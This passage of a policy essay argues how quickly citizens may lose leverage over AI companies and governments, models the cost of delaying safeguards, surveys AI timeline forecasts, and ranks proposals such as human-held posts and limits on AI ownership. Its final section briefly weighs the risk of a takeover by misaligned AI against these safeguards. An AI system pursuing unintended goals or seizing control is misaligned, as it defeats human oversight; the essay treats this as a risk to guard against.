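Anthropic's bill would bar companies from tying an evaluator's fee to the result. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this isn't enough. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, studied 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories went on to pollute less.

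AI companies could likewise pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign an evaluator to each company. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because few people can evaluate an advanced model and many of them have worked for the companies. Rechecking evaluations matters as much as who pays for them, because evaluators have a reason to be careful if they expect someone to check their work.

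A drafting disclosure rule would require legislators and agencies to publish any text that a company supplies. The leak of Anthropic's bill accidentally tested this idea. Outsiders found the problems over a weekend, and the company promised changes within days. If the text had first appeared inside a long bill just before a vote, critics would have had less time and might not have known where it came from. A company could avoid the rule by giving advice over the phone, so legislators would also have to record meetings.

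Moss and Carpenter list other defences, including officials assigned to argue against their own agency's plans, and White House review of what an agency fails to do as well as what it does. Reviewing inaction is especially relevant to corrosive capture, because an industry that wants weak enforcement benefits when an agency does nothing.

A review date requires officials to re-examine a law after a fixed period, and a sunset clause ends the law unless the legislature renews it. Both offer a chance to correct rules that lawmakers wrote in ignorance or that an industry distorted. But a sunset clause also lets opponents end a safeguard by blocking its renewal, when they would otherwise have to pass a repeal.

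In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52–47 to extend the ban by attaching it to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's supporters then helped defeat it, and the ban expired that September. One of the strongest sections of the Voting Rights Act lasted longer. It required places with a history of discrimination to get federal approval before changing their voting rules, and was due to last five years from 1965. Congress renewed it four times, most recently in 2006. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula that decided which places it covered, partly because Congress had renewed the section without updating the decades-old data behind the formula.

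The conflict with durability is worse if citizens are losing leverage. Suppose a safeguard needs renewal every five years and has an 80% chance of being renewed each time. Its chance of passing all five renewals in its first 25 years is about 33%. If the chance of each renewal drops to 40% after the first two, the chance of passing all five falls to about 4%.

Legislators can avoid much of this by putting the expiry date on whatever they concede to the industry. In the June draft, preemption would have lapsed after three years, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. AI companies would then have needed a new majority to keep the states from acting, while the federal safety rules could have stayed in force. Exemptions and revenue thresholds could expire in the same way. The safeguard itself could have a review date but no sunset clause, so it would stay in force if the legislature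 did nothing. The drawback is that any errors in the safeguard would also remain, and the companies might be the only ones with enough influence to get them changed.

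## How fast the window is closing and how one could tell

Anyone deciding whether to accept a flawed safeguard now or hold out for a better one needs to know how quickly citizens are losing leverage, but nobody has measured this. Leverage could fall steadily, drop suddenly, or fall and recover several times as the public reacts to AI, and the risk of waiting is very different in each case.

### A slope, a drop or a cycle

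A steady decline would come from feedback loops that work through many small decisions. Kulveit and colleagues describe one called anticipatory disinvestment. If people expect AI to take over a kind of work, companies stop training staff for it and students stop learning it. Fewer people can then do the work, which makes AI harder to avoid. This can start years before AI is good enough to do the work. Sahoo describes a similar process in government, where officials lose the ability to judge AI's recommendations once it bypasses them. A remedy for one loop can also feed another. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on it at a time when it no longer depends on them.

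A sudden drop requires a threshold at which some source of leverage disappears. For example, rivals would agree to share power only until one of them has won. Staff at AI companies also have leverage, because they could refuse to work for an employer that crossed certain lines. Forethought suggests that they organise soon, because they will lose most of this influence once AI automates their research.

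*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines a related question, whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they want to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting advanced AI. The paper lists fifteen developments that could take this ability away, several of which involve crossing a threshold. Training a leading model may take 100,000 chips, which inspectors could find, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

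Gradual progress can lead to a threshold too. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If that continued, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only one after about ten and a half years at the slow rate, or less than three at the fast rate. A limit on what AI systems may own would be very hard to enforce if anyone could train a capable system at home.

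In a cycle, AI causes visible harm, angry voters win some protections, and attention moves elsewhere until the next scandal. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technical progress. A financial crash, a war or a political backlash could interrupt that progress. The backlash could come early. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which studies the politics of AI and work in 33 parliaments, points out that workers lose power when software monitors them or overrides their judgement, well before anyone becomes unemployed. Politicians can therefore take up the issue before settled groups of winners and losers form.

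*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the history of the internet to warn that opportunities to set policy don't stay open indefinitely. This is true whether those opportunities come and go or are declining permanently. Another scandal can reopen an opportunity that closed because people lost interest, but it may not help if the opportunity closed because people are no longer needed.

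A more lasting recovery is also possible. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models a future in which cheap AI catches up with the most expensive systems, spreading power to individuals. The paper calls the period before that a "governance window" because rules can target a few large developers, though small groups can also accumulate power during it. On this view, AI companies would become harder to regulate at about the time citizens regained some power. But a good model on a home computer wouldn't give its owner land, factories or a police force, so anyone who had acquired those earlier would keep an advantage.

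### What waiting costs

Suppose supporters of a safeguard have a 20% chance of enacting it in the first year, and the yearly chance halves every *h* years. Counting the first year as 0, the chance in year *t*, if the safeguard hasn't already passed, is

*p*ₜ = 0.2 × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The chance of success at some point in ten years is 1 minus the chance of failing every time:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁) … (1 − *p*₉)

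If *h* is 2, the yearly chances of success are 20%, 14.1%, 10%, 7.1% and so on, down to 0.9% in the tenth year. The chances of failure are therefore 0.8, 0.859, 0.9, 0.929 and so on. All ten multiply to 0.494, so *P* is about 51%. Supporters who start three years late miss the first three attempts. The other seven chances of failure multiply to 0.798, so their chance of success is about 20%.

If *h* is 10, the ten chances of failure multiply to 0.197, so those who start at once have about an 80% chance of success. Those who start late face only the last seven, which multiply to 0.367, so their chance of success is about 63%.

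The table adds a sudden drop, a cycle, and a case in which the yearly chance first rises with growing public concern and then falls. All the inputs are illustrative. A yearly chance of 20% is probably far too high for a safeguard as costly to the industry as public ownership of half its shares.

| Pattern | Yearly chance of enactment | Start now | Start three years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast decline | 20%, halving every 2 years | 51% | 20% |
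| Slow decline | 20%, halving every 10 years | 80% | 63% |
| Sudden drop | 20% for three years, then zero | 49% | 0% |
| Cycle | 5%, but 40% in the fifth and tenth years | 76% | 72% |
| Rise, then fall | 20%, 25%, 30% and 35%, then halving every 2 years | 88% | 71% |

Waiting would lower the chance of enacting safeguards even if supporters lost no leverage. If the yearly chance stayed at 20%, starting three years late would reduce the total chance from 89% to 79%, because supporters would have fewer attempts.

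People who start now have almost the same chance under the fast decline as under the sudden drop, but anyone who waits until after a sudden drop has no chance. They would also get no warning, because the chance is as good in the third year as in the first. In the cycle, missing three quiet years barely reduces the chance of success, as long as supporters have a bill ready when the scandal comes.

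Waiting lowers the chance of success by 17 points even when public concern is rising, because the calculation assumes that a failed attempt uses up no resources. Real campaigns run out of money and allies. If concern is rising, supporters who can make only one serious attempt would do best to wait until the fourth year, when their chance would be 35%. Under the fast decline, an attempt in that year would have only a 7% chance.

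Even if supporters kept trying forever, their total chance of success would reach about 96% under the slow decline but never more than 52% under the fast one. People could therefore lose a safeguard permanently without any sudden point of no return. The speed of decline also affects whether to wait in the earlier example of capture, where a law would be worth 5 today or 7.5 in five years. At a steady rate of decline, waiting for the better law makes sense only if the yearly chance takes more than about eight and a half years to halve.

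The formula probably makes all these totals too high, because it treats each year's outcome as independent. A bill that fails because its opponents are powerful will usually face the same opponents a year later.

### What forecasts of AI progress imply

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, expects very fast change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so capable that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

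Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this speedup a chance of under 4%. Their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

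Outsiders can't easily check this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, and that much of that evidence was ambiguous. The forecasters also revise their dates often. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the spring. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) barely changed the dates in August, but they moved sharply in November. The forecasters' predictions have so far been somewhat early. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

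If they are right this time, and leverage falls soon after AI can do all office work, the Congress that opens in January 2027 may have only one or two annual sessions to act. Its chance of success would be 20% with one attempt, or 36% with two at the same odds. The Texas legislature, which normally meets only in odd years, would have one regular session, ending around the start of June. The EU, which took more than three years to adopt its AI Act, couldn't pass a comparable law in time.

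Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. He gave 2040 as his median date for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion with Kokotajlo hosted by Patel (2026). They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident that this self-improvement would last long. Kokotajlo thinks it probably would, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would quickly disappear once AI did all the research.

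From 2027 to the end of 2039, Congress will hold thirteen annual sessions and Americans will elect a president three times. The later sessions would be less useful, since people would lose leverage well before full automation. Erdil also sees about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Suppose that would end the window after two sessions, giving an effort that starts now a 35% chance of success, and that otherwise leverage would decline slowly, giving it an 80% chance. Starting now would succeed about 71% of the time (0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 80%), and starting three years late about 50%. So even Erdil's forecast is a reason not to wait.

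In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. For example, AI might find new drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This gap is relevant to METR's estimate, which concerns improvement on well-specified tasks.

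In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Arvind Narayanan also argues against a sudden drop. He says that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he allows that self-improving AI could bring a break with past patterns. He gives no date, so his view can't be used to estimate how many legislative sessions remain. *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor first set out their position, compares AI with electricity and the internet. American factories took roughly forty years to reorganise around electric power. If AI took even half as long, ten Congresses would sit during those twenty years.

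The forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Lifland and colleagues mainly predict what AI will be able to do, while Kapoor and colleagues predict how quickly organisations will change in response. People keep their leverage as long as companies, ministries and armies still depend on them. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore arrive in 2027 while most people kept their leverage into the 2030s, unless that researcher soon produced AI that could overcome the obstacles to its own use.

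Institutional friction helps citizens only if it delays companies and ministries more than it delays legislatures, which are slow too. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), most of a panel of experts on European AI policy expected AI to outstrip governments' capacity to regulate it within ten years.

### Five things to watch

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and other capital, the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. These would measure how far AI has displaced people. The five indicators below measure political leverage more directly.

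The fate of bills that the industry opposes is the most direct sign of how fast the window is closing, provided the count covers only costly bills that the leading companies oppose together. But a single bill provides almost no information about the speed of decline. In the numerical example, the chance of getting no law in the first three years is 62% under the fast decline and 54% under the slow one, so three years of failure favour the fast decline by only 1.15 to 1. If ten similar but independent bills all failed for three years, the odds would be about 4 to 1. On product safety, the trend so far favours citizens. No structural safeguard has yet had a serious test, though Irwin and colleagues expect the new Congress to consider proposals that the last one would have dismissed.

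Labour's share of tax revenue measures how much a government needs its workers. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes brought in about 84% of US federal revenue in the 2024 financial year, and corporate income tax about 11%. But individuals also pay income tax on dividends and gains from selling shares, so a boom in AI shares could make the government look more dependent on workers when the extra revenue came from capital. Payroll taxes, which brought in about 35% of revenue, are a better measure. One year's figures cannot show a trend, and Ross's results on oil suggest that taxes explain only a small part of citizens' leverage.

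Enforcement against large AI companies tests whether existing laws still bind them. A low number of penalties could mean that companies are obeying the law or that regulators are afraid of them. A better measure would start from known violations and record how long a penalty took, how large it was compared with the company's revenue, and whether the company changed what it did. The European Commission has begun questioning companies under the AI Act, and Irwin and colleagues expect Congress to investigate how AI companies responded to recent hacking incidents. Neither is a penalty, so it is still unclear whether enforcement is weakening or strengthening.

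Public concern is high after the midterms. It indicates whether people want to use their leverage, but they could be furious and still have very little of it. What they ask for also matters. *Meeting the Coming Wave* distinguishes policies that compensate people for losses from policies that set conditions on how employers use AI or give workers more of a say. If voters and parties came to ask only for compensation, concern could stay high while people gave up the means to protect what they received.

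The last indicator is officials' dependence on AI suppliers. One could measure it by how long a ministry could keep working if its main supplier withdrew, and whether its staff could do the essential work unaided. Governments rarely test this, and their contracts are often confidential. This indicator may still deserve the most weight, because Barnett classifies AI companies' political influence as reversible but society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse.

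Nobody publishes a measure of officials' dependence on AI, and the nearest evidence is about ordinary users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, found people treating AI as an authority and apparently following its scripts for personal decisions word for word. In data from users who gave feedback, potentially disempowering conversations became more common over time. The study couldn't determine why, and users who give feedback may not be typical.

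| Indicator | Reading that would suggest closure | Reading that would suggest the reverse | Direction in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills the industry opposes | Costly bills keep failing despite public support | Congress passes one over united opposition | Favours citizens on product safety, untested on structural safeguards |
| Labour's part in tax revenue | Payroll taxes shrink and AI profits replace them | Payroll taxes hold steady as AI spreads | Unknown |
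| Enforcement | Known violations bring no penalty | Penalties make large companies change course | Unclear |
| Public concern | Concern stays high but changes nothing, or fades while dependence grows | Concern leads to new laws and enforcement | High |
| Officials' dependence on suppliers | Ministries can't operate without one company | Ministries can switch supplier or work unaided | Probably rising |

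Several readings together are more informative than any one alone. If bills fail while few people care about AI, the likely cause is inattention, which a scandal could end. If they fail while concern is high and officials depend heavily on the companies, lost leverage is a much better explanation. If leverage rises after each scandal and then falls, the useful comparison is between one peak of public anger and the next. The window is probably closing if each scandal produces a weaker law than the last.

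None of the five would give much warning of a sudden drop, because all of them could look healthy until it happened. Barnett concludes that there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return, so governments should act early. The best available warning is probably a measure of how much AI research AI systems are doing, but METR's report shows that the public sees little of that evidence.

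Even a clear warning might not lead anyone to act. Forethought worries that if every advance is modest, people will struggle to agree that anything serious is happening. It suggests agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as the point when AI does half the work of machine learning researchers. *The Digital Gorilla* likewise argues that monitoring needs to be paired with conditions that signal when to intervene. A legislature could write a trigger into a safeguard now, so that stricter limits took effect automatically and supporters didn't have to win another vote with less leverage. But AI companies, which hold most of the data, would then have a strong reason to dispute the measurement.

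## Which safeguards the timing argument puts first

If the shortest forecasts are right, legislatures have a year or two to act, which is too little time to pass every proposal on the list. Supporters of safeguards need to decide which to attempt first, and they can't decide by importance alone, because even a vital law can wait if it will be just as easy to pass in ten years.

### Four questions about any safeguard

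1. Will it get harder to enact?
2. Does it keep later reforms possible?
3. Can people design it well today?
4. Can people correct a mistake in it?

A safeguard usually gets harder to enact because companies come to depend on what it forbids, or because citizens lose leverage. If neither is likely, the safeguard can wait. Among urgent safeguards, those that keep later reforms possible should come first.

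Poor design matters less if people can correct it. In the earlier example of capture, a law would be worth 5 today or 7.5 in five years. If legislators have a chance *c* of fixing today's law within those five years, passing it now is worth about 5 + 2.5*c*. Waiting is then better only if the chance of passing the law later, as a share of the chance today, is more than

(5 + 2.5*c*)/7.5

That is 67% if nobody can fix the law and 83% if there is an even chance of fixing it. The formula leaves out the risk that opponents will use the same opportunity to weaken the law.

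### Six proposals under the test

People still hold nearly all the posts that a law might reserve for them, such as judge or military commander, so doing so today would burden governments little. Once a ministry has automated a post, the same law would force it to hire and train someone, perhaps when nobody still knows the work. If a post is reserved by mistake, the error is fairly easy to correct, because a legislature can take the post off the list with one vote. But Drago and Laine worry that a president or prime minister with AI could act before slower courts and legislatures responded, and so escape any check. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a day to say hello. Human judges and legislators would therefore need AI help to keep up, but they would also need to remain able to work without it.

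Campaign finance reform helps with every later contest because it reduces what money can buy. Drago and Laine want it immediately, along with stronger anti-corruption laws. Lawmakers need to know little about AI to write it. In the United States, however, Supreme Court rulings prevent Congress from capping independent election spending. A statute could require more disclosure or match small donations with public money, but neither measure would do much to restrain super PACs.

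Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on company boards or serving as senior executives. They admit this sounds silly now, but they want the principle in law before companies are tempted to hand over these roles. The timing argument fits this proposal unusually well. AI systems can't legally own property today, so hardly anyone would lose money from a ban, and anyone who later objected to it would have to get it repealed. Enforcement is the weak point, because of the evasion Mowshowitz expects.

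Public stakes in AI companies get more expensive as the companies grow. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that shares automatically grow with the economy's capital, whereas the owners of that capital would lobby to make a basic income grow more slowly. Whether a public stake keeps later reforms possible depends on who votes the shares, and nobody has a convincing answer yet. A government could start with a small stake and settle that question before it acquires more.

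The case for taxing AI use early is weaker. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), by Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez, proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count to bill customers. At a rate of 10%, a company that sold $1 of tokens would owe 10 cents to the government of the customer's country. The paper argues that such taxes must pass before governments that depend on AI revenue lose all incentive to look after their citizens.

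But a government that no longer needed its citizens would still want money, so it would have a reason to tax AI later. It would, however, lose its reason to spend the revenue on people. A token tax doesn't solve that problem unless the law also fixes how the revenue is spent. Otherwise, the tax could make the country more like a rentier state. The paper's proposed tax also exempts AI that businesses buy for their own operations. A company that replaced its clerks with AI would apparently owe nothing, so the tax would do little to keep people employed.

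Enforcement is unsolved too. Companies could under-report tokens, especially the hidden ones that models use while reasoning. Irwin, Wu and Barez accept that auditors would currently need access to models' inner workings and would have no reliable way to find companies running open models on their own computers. *Redistributive Policies* finds that a token tax could reduce inequality in the short run but in the long run is the least effective policy it examined, because income would shift from software to scarce hardware. It also discusses auctioning permits to build computing hardware and robots, and sharing the proceeds equally. The permits would be harder to evade than a token tax because companies would have to pay before they built anything.

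Finally, a legislature can pass a law that takes effect only when some measure reaches a threshold. Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest phasing in their tax once AI profits reach "transformative levels". A distant cost may provoke less opposition, but the EU's AI Act shows that opponents can use the time before a law applies to delay it. To keep AI companies from disputing the measurement, a legislature could use government figures, for example by starting the tax when payroll taxes fall from about 35% of federal revenue to 25%. That trigger might come too late to protect workers' power to strike.

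The table gives rough judgements for the United States.

| Proposal | Harder to enact later? | Keeps later reforms possible? | Good design possible now? | Mistakes correctable? | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human officials in key posts | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | High |
| Campaign finance reform | Yes | Yes | Yes, within court limits | Yes | High |
| Limits on AI ownership and company posts | Yes, once companies depend on AI in these roles | Partly | The rule, but not its enforcement | Yes | High |
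| Public stakes in AI companies | Yes, as the price rises | Depends on who votes the shares | Partly | Hard if the public has sold its shares | Medium, starting small |
| Laws with a threshold | Probably | Depends on the law | Only with a reliable measure | Yes, before the trigger | Medium, as part of another law |
| Token tax | Unclear | Very little | No | Yes | Low |

Preventing federal preemption would rank above all six because it takes no new legislation and would let states keep passing stronger laws. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that even Amodei now says a federal bill should mainly set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas.

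### How a short hold on power becomes a long one

A government or company can end up with permanent rule without planning for it. William MacAskill of Forethought imagines leaders who can secure their position for only ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, and then use the twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it means the point of no return could come long before anyone has the technology to hold power indefinitely.

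The sequence can fail at any stage. If each extension has a 90% chance of success, leaders who start with ten secure years have an 81% chance of completing both extensions and holding power for seventy years. But later extensions may be easier, because the leaders would have better surveillance and fewer rivals. Opponents should therefore concentrate on the first extension, for example by refusing to renew emergency powers or to postpone an election.

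The same reasoning makes temporary safeguards more valuable. If a ban on AIs serving as company directors lasts only ten years, people keep control of boardrooms for that time and can use it to win stronger safeguards. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have done something similar with liberal values, which have survived and gained power for more than two centuries, although this also took a great deal of luck and a civil war.

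### Bargains that need uncertainty

Some agreements, such as one between two rivals racing to superintelligence, become impossible once people learn who will win, even if nobody has lost leverage yet. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares these agreements to insurance. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do whatever people can.) A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy while neither knows whether lightning will hit the house, but not after it has hit.

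The full paper, Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), applies this to the United States and China. Suppose each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage through AI, and the winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Suppose also that each government values every tenfold increase equally, so that going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Each would then value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, which is two tenfold increases above 1 and two below 10,000, while an equal split would give each of them 5,000.

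In general, a side with probability *p* of winning would accept any guarantee above 10,000ᵖ units. The table shows how the range of deals both sides would accept shrinks as one side's advantage grows.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite would accept | Least its rival would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 |

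An equal split stays possible until the favourite's chance of winning passes about 92%. Above that, the favourite would accept only a larger share. Forethought concludes that such deals happen "early, or never".

The gains depend on both governments being cautious. A government that valued every unit equally would value the gamble at slightly more than 5,000 and refuse an equal split. The bargain also protects only the governments, since they could divide the future evenly while each ignored its own people. It would still leave more than one political system, which Forethought expects would allow comparison, competition and trade between different values.

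Enforcement may be a bigger problem, because the side that pulled ahead would have the most to gain from breaking the agreement. Forethought suggests that the powers could grow at the same pace and punish small violations, or jointly build an AI-controlled force that upheld the terms. Forethought is more hopeful than not that something would work, but these mechanisms don't exist yet, and the leaders would have to stake everything on them.

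Forethought worries most that people would make enormous commitments before they were wise enough to do so. Societies don't let children sign long-term employment contracts, and adults may understand the value of future resources about as poorly as children understand those contracts. Someone who could no longer earn a wage would also have no way to recover from a bad deal. Forethought proposes tests of understanding, ways to cancel badly misjudged deals, and a cap on how much anyone can commit, such as 10% of their eventual share.

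A bargain between great powers is therefore urgent but hard to design and correct, which favours a limited first agreement. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know what the continent was worth. By the time an AI agreement came up for review, though, one side might be far stronger and could dictate new terms.

### Making the window last longer

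Supporters of safeguards could also try to give themselves more time. Drago and Laine want to prolong the period in which companies and governments need human work by developing AI that makes people more productive, such as tools that a small business can adapt to its own knowledge, rather than agents that do the whole job. A longer transition would let more people build skills and ownership, and would give political movements time to form. They fear that the worst outcome would be for a society to notice full automation coming and then undergo it within one election cycle.

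Drago and Laine don't claim that this would last forever. They said people had "at least a few years" in 2025, when they projected that it would be almost seven years before AI could reliably handle month-long software tasks. Forecasts have become much shorter since then. A company will choose a tool that lets it keep its staff only if using that tool is better or cheaper than replacing them. Governments could change this by cutting taxes on wages, which make human workers more expensive, or by keeping their own staff.

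The other approach is to slow AI development itself. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into better AI, and Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

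These measures would gain little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though this may be slightly too low. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout a rapid acceleration, the wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The legal wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar result from the same forecasting model. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

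Five months is less than one annual session of Congress, so a delay of a year would matter more. If each session had a 20% chance of success, a third session would raise the total chance from 36% to 49%. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) suggests starting with American regulation, which would also slow Chinese companies by giving them weaker models to copy. But a pause in development wouldn't stop companies from replacing people with the AI they already had, so it would preserve less leverage than its length suggests.

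The two approaches also conflict. Drago and Laine oppose giving any central authority the power to halt AI, because whoever held that power might never give it up. They would spread AI widely and invest in defences such as disease monitoring and more secure software. If those defences failed, a catastrophe could lead to the centralised control they fear. A waiting period that applied equally to every leading company would concentrate less power than a single national AI project, but someone would still have to decide which models the waiting period covered.

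### The case for putting something else first

Many people who worry about AI would put any structural safeguard second to preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and says the main goal should be to avoid building dangerous AI until people know how to make it safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. *Redistributive Policies* concedes that a takeover would make its proposals irrelevant.

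A simple model shows what someone must believe to accept this priority. Let *r* be the risk of a takeover and *s* the chance that safeguards hold if there isn't one. Count a takeover as 0, a future with safeguards as 1, and a future in which a few people control AI and everyone else loses influence as *v*. The expected value is

(1 − *r*) × [*s* + (1 − *s*)*v*]

If *r* is 30% and *s* is 20%, cutting *r* by one percentage point does more good than raising *s* by one point when *v* is above a third. If *r* is 60% instead, the threshold for *v* falls to a sixth. So the case for putting misalignment first requires a high risk of takeover or the belief that losing political influence would still leave most people with a fairly good future. It also assumes that both probabilities are equally easy to change. MacAskill adds that anyone who thinks rule by AI would be worse than rule by people is already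 comparing kinds of future civilisation, and so can't dismiss comparisons between human-run futures as hopeless.

Others would leave institutional problems to future AI advisers, who could design a public fund or a voting system far better than anyone can today. This is a good reason to postpone complicated designs. But postponing every safeguard makes sense only if the advice will be honest, the people in power will want it, and citizens will still be able to make them follow it. Even a perfect constitution would be useless to people who had no way to enact it, so the later advice would be useful only if earlier safeguards had preserved citizens' leverage.

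A more practical objection is that political effort is scarce and should go to rules that already have support, such as safety testing or limits on data centres. The four questions leave out the chance of success, so campaigning for a high-priority safeguard could still waste effort. But those who take this view must believe that a popular victory will build support for harder reforms. Support instead fell after Britain abolished the slave trade and after Congress passed its weak railway law, when many people thought the work was done.

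Supporters can partly avoid this choice by adding structural provisions to popular bills, as California did with whistleblower protections in SB 53. A testing bill could also require a human official to sign each approval and prevent federal law from overriding stronger state rules. Each addition would give opponents another reason to fight the bill, so this approach works best for provisions that cost companies little today.
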